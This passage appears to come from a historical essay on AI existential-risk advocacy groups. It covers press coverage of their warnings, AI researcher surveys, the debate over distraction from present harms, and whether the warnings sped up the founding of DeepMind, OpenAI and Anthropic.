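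The Asilomar conference in California in January 2017 was a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference, and all three founders of CSER took part, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). This time FLI produced a list of 23 principles, including that AI developers should cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety, and that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. FLI had left such risks out of the text it asked people to sign two years earlier, but by 2017 several thousand researchers were willing to endorse a document that mentioned them.

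The principles could not be enforced, and it was hard to tell whether a company had broken one. More than a dozen other groups later published principles. Some may have followed FLI's example, but AI was becoming commercially important, and companies and governments had their own reasons to issue statements about ethics.

*Slaughterbots*, a short film released in November 2017, was meant to reach a wider audience than a private meeting without journalists could. In it, swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to find and kill people, and Russell appears at the end to urge viewers to support action against such weapons. It was FLI's most overt publicity to that point. Some defence specialists thought the scenario unrealistic, and Russell and three colleagues from FLI published a reply in 2018. The film spread widely online, but its effect on governments is hard to separate from that of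 the campaign around it.

### Belfield's assessment in 2020

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) was an early attempt to explain what these efforts had achieved. Haydn Belfield worked at CSER, which had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. He interviewed activists and diplomats anonymously. He counted FLI's letters and principles as activism, alongside protests by technology workers, and thought AI researchers had won some notable successes since 2013.

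He explained these in two ways. First, AI researchers are an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and want similar policies. Such groups have most influence when an issue is new and technical, officials are willing to listen, and the members agree. Second, most AI researchers are employees whom companies find hard to replace. In 2018 a specialist with little experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year, so a threat to leave was expensive for an employer.

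The bargaining explanation fits the clearest successes. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced they would not work with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not develop such weapons. The same month, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract. In both cases the signatories made a specific request of one institution and could harm it if it refused.

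FLI's letters to governments lacked this kind of leverage, because researchers can refuse to work for Google but cannot make a government sign a treaty. The January 2015 letter needed no leverage, since nobody was being asked to give anything up, which helps explain why it succeeded so quickly.

Belfield is less convincing about the effects of the Puerto Rico conference. He lists research groups and institutions that AI researchers set up between 2014 and 2017, including OpenAI, which began in December 2015, and Russell's centre at Berkeley. Many of them were founded after the conference, but this does not show that the conference led to their creation. One group on the list, on fairness in machine learning, started in December 2014, a month before the conference. Interest in the effects of AI was already growing, and FLI both encouraged it and benefited from it.

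He expected the debate to become more political and its terms more fixed, leaving experts less room to shape it. He also saw that universities were training many more AI specialists. If supply caught up with demand, companies could more easily ignore their staff, and a larger group that had not all attended the same small conferences might be less united.

Some later events support these worries. The community did divide, most visibly over extinction. Victories inside companies also proved reversible. Google promised after the Maven protest not to develop AI for weapons, but removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. In a February 2026 statement about an ultimatum from the US Department of War, Tegmark argued that safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to act. Two Google employees had made a similar complaint in 2018, writing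 that staff could not be the only safeguard against bad decisions.

Employees of AI companies still speak out, even though the companies are now far larger. According to FLI's newsletter of August 2026, more than 1,000 employees had asked for a "slowdown option". FLI had won over researchers in 2015 by leaving any such request out of its letter.

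## What publicity did to the groups' standing

FLI's founders were careful about publicity in January 2015. They kept journalists out of the Puerto Rico conference, and their open letter did not mention danger or extinction. Such caution makes sense if public warnings can damage research, as critics of these warnings often argue.

The objection to publicity makes three claims, each of which could be false. The first is that the press turns the warnings into science fiction, which anyone can check by comparing the coverage with what the groups wrote. The second is that this coverage offends AI researchers. Some of them would have rejected the warnings in any form, so the evidence has to show that the coverage itself turned people against the subject. The third is that the subject's bad name keeps talented people away. If so, the subject should have attracted fewer or weaker researchers than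 it would have without the publicity.

### What the press made of the warnings

FHI had no trouble getting attention. Sandberg writes that its subjects naturally interested people, and that the staff were often worried about "too much media exposure". The exposure took up their time and attention, and it could sometimes lead to "cascades of misunderstanding" of their work.

He lists some British headlines as examples, though he finds them amusing. *The Sun* connected an Oxford professor's warning with nuclear weapons and "Skynet-style AI", after the computer network in the *Terminator* films that becomes conscious and tries to exterminate humanity. *The Telegraph* wrote of "three boffins to save the world". The word "boffins" makes researchers look comical but doesn't distort their argument. The comparison with Skynet is more damaging, because FHI was worried about a system that harms people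 while pursuing some other goal, and such a system need not be conscious or hate anyone.

FHI could not have avoided this treatment by keeping quiet about AI. Another of Sandberg's headlines, also from *The Sun*, was about hibernating robotic aliens. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working on an Oxford programme about future technology, claimed that automation may put 47 per cent of jobs at risk. Sandberg calls the claim widely cited and misunderstood, and it had nothing to do with extinction. FHI's staff also wrote many popular articles, for *New Scientist* and *The Conversation* among others, which gave them some control over how readers first came across their ideas.

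CSER invited attention from the start. Whitehead's article about it had a headline about risks that could "annihilate mankind", which is a dramatic but fair description of what the centre studies. More serious journalism could be just as dramatic. In November 2015 *The New Yorker* titled its long article about Bostrom "The Doomsday Invention".

The field's own magazines covered FLI's 2015 letter soberly. AAAI's magazine printed it, and *Communications of the ACM* reported the terms of the grant competition that followed. But the letter's mild wording did not change how other writers introduced the subject. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution four months after the letter, begins with the fear of a "killer AI", and Fortune was still writing about killer robots in March 2016.

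The press distorted the warnings, often into predictions of a conscious and malicious machine that might arrive soon, and people who took the danger seriously had to spend some of their effort on corrections. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) explains that the concern is not that a machine will suddenly "wake up" and want to kill everyone. It recommends early research because making advanced AI safe may take several decades, and does not claim that such AI is close.

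### How AI researchers reacted

Andrew Ng made the best-known hostile remark. He had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before moving to Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview in Splinter, he said he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars: it might be a terrible problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could usefully work on it yet.

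Ng was partly answering the argument as films present it. He said he saw no path from current software to software that turned evil, and that most people he talked to did not think they were on the way to sentient machines. MIRI and FHI had not claimed that software would turn evil or that researchers were on the way to sentient machines. Ng's interviewer had also raised sentience, so this is a fair example of press distortion affecting what a researcher thought he had to refute.

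Ng would probably have disagreed with the groups even if the press had described their concerns accurately. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. By then, translation systems had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet they still translated far worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it. If human-level AI was hundreds of years away, work on its safety could wait.

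Others attacked the comparison with Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote a reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and scientists already put huge resources into making AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This refutes the analogy but doesn't address Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work productively on something so distant.

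Michael Littman, another AI researcher, had a similar complaint. In an interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite, he compared trying to make such AI safe before anyone understood it to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. But he also said that raising awareness was fine, which fits poorly with the objection to publicity, since his doubts were about the research. Ng was also milder than his famous remark suggests. He told Fortune in 2016 that he did not object to people starting committees to study the problem, but did not want to be on one.

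Some critics objected to who was giving the warnings. The post on Marginal Revolution noted that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted people who were. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued that the popular dystopian picture rests on confusing intelligence with autonomy. FLI's letter was not a full answer to this objection, because the leading AI researchers who signed it had not said they were afraid.

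J. Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, recalled that his former colleague Kevin Warwick had made a very similar prediction in a 1997 book. Warwick wrote that some robots already had the brain power of an insect, and he expected robots with the brain power of a cat soon. AI researchers remembered such forecasts, so they had a reason to distrust a new one whatever they thought of the newspapers.

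### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Etzioni was also unhappy with the news coverage of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he collected figures to answer it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for long and important records in the field. It asked when "we will achieve" superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

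Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose "never". Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Bostrom too thought human-level AI might well come later than the typical expert predicted. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic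 risks of climate change. The same figures could have supported a headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

They added that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI, and that more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that it would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This is better evidence than Etzioni's on whether experts were worried, but it does not show that most of them took extinction seriously, since an outcome can be bad on balance without killing everyone.

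In his response that November, Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted the apology. The remark, from a senior member of the field, is a clear case of the hostility that the objection predicts. But Etzioni, one of the most prominent critics, distinguished Bostrom's work from the headlines and was willing to discuss the argument. Etzioni's own article had also claimed more than his data could support, so exaggeration in the press helped both sides.

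### Researchers' opinion since 2016

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, the research project she leads, have run their survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. It covers people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the results of the 2024 survey.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Finding |
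|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome such as human extinction |
| 2022 | 738 | Even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Even chance of the same by 2047; the press again reported a 5 per cent chance of extinction |
| 2024 | 1,580 | AI Impacts' own summary: "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" |

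The press misreported the 5 per cent figure. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of early January 2024 all claimed that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure was a median, which means only that at least half of the respondents gave 5 per cent or more and at least half gave 5 per cent or less. The researchers had not calculated a shared estimate, and many disagreed strongly.

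Researchers who gave AI a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction did not necessarily support MIRI or FHI. In a University College London study described by Responsible AI UK, only 3 per cent of AI researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. Larger shares were most worried about malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) or jobs (7 per cent). This is compatible with the earlier results, because a researcher can believe that AI has a one-in-twenty chance of causing extinction and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

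*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at everything was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. The 2023 respondents put the chance of this happening by 2027 at 10 per cent. They were much less inclined than Ng had been in 2015 to think the problem was hundreds of years away.

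The surveys cannot show whether the groups' warnings caused this, or whether the warnings are the reason some researchers remain unconvinced. Sandkühler and colleagues ran one survey in the summer of 2022 and the next in October 2023. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, FLI published its letter asking for a pause, and leading scientists and company heads signed a statement about the risk of extinction. By October 2023 nearly every respondent had seen both the new systems and the new warnings. Separating the two effects would require researchers who had seen only the systems or only the warnings.

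AI Impacts held its first survey in 2016, two years after *Superintelligence* was published, so it cannot show what researchers thought before the publicity. The pool of respondents also changed, from two conferences in the 2022 survey to six conferences and journals in the 2023 survey. Some of the younger respondents may have gone into AI partly because of the warnings.

Progress is a more likely explanation than publicity for the earlier dates, since respondents also predicted specific achievements, such as when an AI system could build a website that processes payments. The performance of new models is directly relevant to such predictions. Opinions about danger could have responded to progress, publicity or both.

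The surveys are still useful evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that years of headlines about killer robots made the danger ridiculous to AI researchers. In that case the median would probably have fallen towards zero, but it was 5 per cent in 2016, and newspapers reported the same figure seven years later.

### Did talented people stay away?

The number of people working on AI safety grew sharply. In 2013 MIRI had one full-time researcher. In 2015, after *Superintelligence* and much excited coverage, nearly 300 teams applied for FLI's grants.

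Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,874 as purely about safety and found 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, of whom just 1,233 had two or more papers. Their definition is also broad, because they began with 114 keywords and then asked a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Many of the authors work on making present systems more reliable and may never think about extinction.

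Even with these reservations, the prediction that talent would stay away looks wrong. The subject may have grown faster without the publicity, since AI as a whole was expanding and safety would have grown with it. But anyone who argues this should be able to name good researchers who avoided the subject because of its reputation. Ng stayed out of it, but he said he did so because the problem was too far away.

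### The charge of distraction

As the subject grew, critics argued that it was getting too much attention, and that talk of extinction makes people neglect harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Interviewees for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar point in 2022. One scholar mentioned the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books, and warned that a danger is not the greatest one just because it is easy to talk about.

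The most prominent criticism came from a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). The editors compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. They thought that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

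Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded CSER, answered that in risk management, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He offered commercial aviation as a crude standard. It has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident for every 10 million flights. Since AI might kill everyone, he argued, the acceptable risk should be lower still. A 5 per cent chance is half a million times the aviation figure.

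Price also recalled the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's seals, had warned against the launch. NASA officials treated the warning with disdain, and under that pressure Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. Price admitted that AI experts disagree far more than the shuttle's engineers did. But he thought that people who want to dismiss the danger have the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing it would do much more harm than a false alarm.

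His principle is a good answer to anyone who thinks the risk deserves no study, but it does less to settle the dispute about publicity. The editors could accept that some people should investigate extinction and still think that headlines about it crowd out more useful news. Price recognised that time and money are limited, and recommended work on both kinds of risk together. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested whether public discussion of extinction takes concern away from present harms.

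### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited through a commercial survey site, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

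Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

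In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, they raised them by 0.25 points. Ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm also rose slightly in the first experiment, by 0.18 points. The increase in the third was smaller and could have been due to chance after correction for the number of tests. If the distraction charge were right, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen.

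The critics' best result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such fall. In all four of its groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

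The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the charge, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. They are less informative about attention, because participants could rate both kinds of danger highly. Editors and legislators have to choose because newspaper space and parliamentary time are limited.

The main results also describe only what people thought just after reading five headlines, so they cannot show what happens after years of coverage or whether a foundation redirects its money. The participants were members of the public, while the critics often worry about politicians, donors and researchers. By 2024 many participants, including some in the control group, must already have heard warnings about extinction, which would make any effect of five more headlines harder to detect. The rewritten headlines resembled those of a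 serious newspaper, so the experiments did not test the effect of sensational headlines about Skynet.

### A field that kept to itself

The groups' reputation also came from how they worked. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", the term Belfield had applied to AI researchers in 2020. Belfield had treated such a community's shared beliefs as a source of influence. Ahmed and colleagues thought the beliefs needed scrutiny because the community's claims were affecting governments and companies.

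Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where several of the researchers worked, lists online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions among the things they studied. The researchers describe a path in which a student reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, follows the debates on a forum, chooses a career to reduce the danger, and then reads papers posted on the same forums. Each step brings the student into contact with people who already agree. MIRI had deliberately created parts of that path when it ran LessWrong and gave away chapters of Yudkowsky's novel.

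Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about extinction escaped some of academia's burdens by creating their own institutions, and perhaps lost some of its strengths. FHI's troubles at Oxford show why they might want to escape. The drawback is that outsiders see fewer results that have had the kind of review they trust. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, could find no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and had to collect many papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers.

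The field is also separate from AI ethics, the study of fairness, accountability and the present social effects of AI. Roytburg and Miller measured this separation using 6,442 papers selected from about 102,000. They linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a single field rose to 90.7 per cent.

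The study found that chance could not explain the separation between safety and ethics researchers in its co-authorship network. But it did not compare this with the separation between other neighbouring specialisms, and people usually write papers with others who work on the same subject. About half of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, which suggests that the separation is stronger in whom people work with than in what they study. The conferences published almost equal numbers of purely safety and purely ethics papers, so their output shows no obvious sign of one field crowding out the other.

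Publicity may have deepened this separation, especially after 2023, when the two sides argued in newspapers about which dangers deserved attention. The network study cannot show whether it did, because it covers only papers from 2020 onward. The separation also has older causes, since safety research grew out of philosophy and transhumanist mailing lists, while AI ethics drew on the social sciences and critical theory.

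Safety and ethics research overlap more than the public quarrel between the two fields suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers and found that both fields were concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend that the two sides work together on these problems while being open about where they disagree.

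## Whether public warnings sped up AI development

One objection to publicity is that some listeners believed the warnings about advanced AI and set out to build it. If so, the organisations most worried about the technology helped speed up its development. Other critics expected most listeners to dismiss talk of extinction, and feared it would make AI safety look ridiculous.

### How a warning can work as an advertisement

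Anyone who warns that AI could overpower humanity is also telling people that such AI is possible and would be extremely powerful. Some ambitious listeners may believe in the power but doubt the danger, while others may accept the danger and decide to build the technology before someone less careful does. Either may start or fund an AI company. Rivals then hurry to keep up, which leaves less time for the safety research that the warning was meant to encourage.

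If public warnings sped up AI development, they would be an example of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom introduced the term in a 2011 paper, where he pointed out that information doesn't have to be secret to be hazardous. Drawing attention to a familiar idea can be enough, because people who could have pursued it at any time may never have thought it worthwhile. Warnings about AI fit this description. They contained no instructions for building anything, and science fiction had made thinking machines familiar decades earlier, but MIRI and FHI added an argument for taking the idea seriously.

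Warnings sped up AI through the founder of an AI company only if the founder acted because of them and nobody else was about to do the same work. Showing that the founder had heard the warnings is not enough.

### DeepMind's first investor

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist, and two colleagues in Britain were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the brain can. Few people were interested in AI then. One colleague, Shane Legg, took Hassabis to MIRI's Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. This account comes from the newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes a talk Hassabis gave in San Francisco that August on different approaches to building AGI.

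Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction. Hassabis told them that he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. Hassabis had once been the world's second-best chess player under 14, and he knew that Thiel loved the game, so he planned to use it to get his attention at a party at Thiel's house. Thiel and his firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), making Thiel DeepMind's first major investor.

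MIRI's conference and its co-founder therefore helped DeepMind get started by supplying an introduction, but the founders already had the idea and the ambition. Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, he was comfortable with DeepMind partly because the investment was so contrarian. A conference with the same guests and no mention of danger might have had the same result.

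The introduction to Thiel mattered more in 2010 than it would have later. By late 2012, Thiel thought DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream to invest more in, and Google and Facebook were both trying to buy it. Without the Summit, the company might have been delayed by a year or two, or not at all, since Hassabis had been planning to reach Thiel anyway.

A warning had a clearer effect on another investor, Elon Musk. About two years after the party, Musk gave Hassabis lunch at SpaceX, his rocket company, and said he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy them too. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. But the warning came from Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, not from MIRI or FHI.

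Jaan Tallinn also invested in DeepMind after its first round, and his fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

### Fear and the founding of OpenAI

Musk tried to buy DeepMind but lost it to Google in 2014. By mid-2015 he had also praised *Superintelligence*, spoken at FLI's conference in Puerto Rico and promised to fund its research grants. At his birthday party that July, he argued with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page looked forward to people merging with machines and to many kinds of intelligence competing for resources. Musk said machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, and the dinner led to OpenAI.

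Musk repeated much of this under oath in April 2026, in a lawsuit accusing Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. He told the jury that AI "could also kill us all" and that he had wanted an open-source non-profit as a counterpoint to Google (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, 2026). He said Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" at the time (AP, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk*, 2026).

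Musk had reasons to tell the story this way. His case depended on having funded a charity, while OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk had pushed for a for-profit structure himself and left when he could not get full control. Metz and colleagues add that he was angry about losing DeepMind. But there is other evidence that he was afraid of AI. Metz and colleagues reported the quarrel more than two years before the trial, after speaking to two of the party's guests.

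In May 2015, before the party, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which became public through the litigation, makes the quarrel with Page look less decisive than Musk's testimony suggests.

The email also shows how a warning about AI can become a reason to build it. For someone who believes that advanced AI is dangerous and that people will develop it regardless, the urgent question is who develops it first. MIRI and FHI had spent years arguing that advanced AI was dangerous. They had not asked anyone to start a company, but they had little practical advice for a rich and worried person who wanted to prevent others from building AI.

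In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when the subject was far from respectable, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was by then a fierce critic of OpenAI, so Altman may have been teasing him. The reporting on Thiel supports Altman's claim about DeepMind. Altman's claim about OpenAI deserves some weight because he helped make the decision to start it, but he did not explain Yudkowsky's part in that decision.

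Yudkowsky regards OpenAI's launch as a disaster for humanity's chances of survival. In his view, people working on advanced AI had begun to cooperate, and Musk destroyed this by turning the problem into a contest over who would own the technology. Hassabis was angry too. He had hoped to gather the best researchers in a single team, somewhat like the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would need to race. In August 2015 Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board and heard its plans. By Mallaby's account, which the LessWrong *Book review* quotes, they then used what they had learned to "double-cross him". Hassabis's hope was perhaps never realistic, because the team would have belonged to Google, and its rivals had no reason to accept that.

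The trial did not settle whose account of the founding was right. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. In an interview that July he accepted that founding OpenAI had sped up the race he had hoped to slow, and cited Anthropic's later split from the company as one effect he had not foreseen. "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," he said, as quoted by MyJoyOnline. Musk now runs a rival company and has an interest in criticising OpenAI, but he was also conceding that his own plan had failed.

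### What would have happened anyway

Powerful AI depended on computing power, data and commercial interest, which came mostly from people the warnings had not influenced. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. They trained it on more than a million labelled photographs from a public collection, using two graphics cards made for video games. Gamers had paid for the development of such chips, and ordinary internet users had supplied many of the pictures.

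Baidu soon offered the three researchers $12 million to join it, and Hinton responded by organising an auction. DeepMind dropped out early and Microsoft later. Google and Baidu then bid against each other until Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google. The final price was about 20 times what Thiel had put into DeepMind two years earlier. Five years after the auction, researchers at Google published the transformer, the type of neural network on which OpenAI based its language models.

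Large companies would therefore very likely have developed powerful AI without the Summit or Bostrom's book, but it is less clear that they would have done so as quickly. A DeepMind system beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, although most researchers had thought this was another ten years away. OpenAI saw the promise of making language models much larger before some of its rivals did. According to the LessWrong review, DeepMind underestimated this approach around 2019 and fell behind for a while.

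OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 also changed how its competitors behaved. AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until then, and Mallaby concludes that the incentives for caution "crumbled" once consumers took to ChatGPT. Google hurried to release its own chatbot, and Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after ChatGPT appeared.

The warnings probably affected when advanced AI was built, and the competition to build it, more than whether anyone would build it. Someone else would have tried very large language models, since the chips, the text and the transformer were all available, but it might have happened later or at a company less eager to release the results. Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. A LessWrong reviewer of his book is unconvinced, because so much of its evidence points to choices that Musk and Altman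 made. The reviewer has the better case for 2015 to 2022, when a few people could still change the pace. Over a longer period, the money at stake would have attracted competitors whatever those people did.

### Whether worried founders ran their companies differently

Even if the warnings brought some companies into existence earlier, founders who took the danger seriously might have run them more safely than others would have. DeepMind's founders tried to do this when they sold the company, insisting that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee its AGI. Facebook offered more money but rejected the conditions, and the founders sold to Google for $650 million. They chose Google partly for safety and partly because Hassabis wanted the computing power it could provide.

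The founders had less control after the sale. Mallaby describes Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, as the keenest to press Google for an ethics and safety board, but the LessWrong reviewer concludes that he lacked the political skills to succeed. In 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

OpenAI moved further from its original form. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports that its 2015 charter committed it to "open source technology for the public benefit" and ruled out private gain. Musk announced his departure in February 2018, and OpenAI suddenly needed money. It formed a for-profit company under the non-profit, took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and largely gave up open source.

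By October 2022 Altman had competitive reasons for releasing a model openly. In an email to the board that became public in the lawsuit (reproduced in Willison, 2026), he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. Either concern about safety or a simple desire to win could explain why he wanted fewer competitors.

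*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal safety board, and that she did not believe he had been telling the truth. This is one former executive's account, but if it is accurate, OpenAI had a check on its releases and its chief executive misled a colleague about whether it applied.

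Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI disliked the commercial direction of the Microsoft deal. They tried to have the board remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 a group of about 15 founded Anthropic, intending to develop AI under very tight controls. Within about two years it had accepted investments of $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

Anthropic also influenced the race before it had released a chatbot. It had built a product similar to ChatGPT but was holding it back. OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release it, and rushed out ChatGPT first. Anthropic therefore helped to end the industry's caution just by being a competitor.

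Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes the founding principles of OpenAI and Anthropic as giving way to an arms race for market share. This is a fair description of the competition, but it omits the internal review and conditions of sale that less worried founders might never have wanted. The founders' fears led to some precautions but did not keep any of these companies out of the race. The judge in Musk's case made a similar point about him, remarking that, despite the risks he described, he was creating a company "in the exact same space".

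### Wei Dai's objection to public mathematics

Research can also draw people towards building advanced AI, so an organisation cannot avoid the hazard just by giving up publicity. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and regular writer on LessWrong, raised this problem in 2013 in an online exchange with Luke Muehlhauser about MIRI's turn to mathematics.

Muehlhauser asked whether Dai was worried that MIRI would become too committed to building a Friendly AI to change course. Dai replied that he was more worried about the other people MIRI would attract. He said MIRI was drawing many people into problems that it thought were safe to work on in public, but that it is hard to predict which problems are safe, because the theory of Friendly AI is closely connected with the theory of how to build AGI at all. Interesting papers would attract people who cared only about the technical puzzles, and those people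 would write more papers and attract others. Dai asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that building a Friendly AI was too dangerous to attempt, or saw that its work was helping people make AI more capable.

Muehlhauser suggested in reply that the two of them discuss the objection in person with Yudkowsky. It was awkward for him because it implied that one of MIRI's selling points, the appeal of its puzzles to mathematicians, was dangerous. Someone who joined for the puzzles would have no particular reason to leave when MIRI became alarmed.

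MIRI's theorems attracted too few people to start the snowball effect that Dai feared, and the most capable AI systems came from deep learning instead. His objection applies better to safety research on deep learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that Jan Leike helped to develop, was meant to help AI systems do what people want. It also made chatbots much more pleasant and useful, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, which had 100 million weekly users by the end of 2023. The safety benefits of this work would be hard to separate from its commercial benefits.

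### MIRI's policy of not publishing

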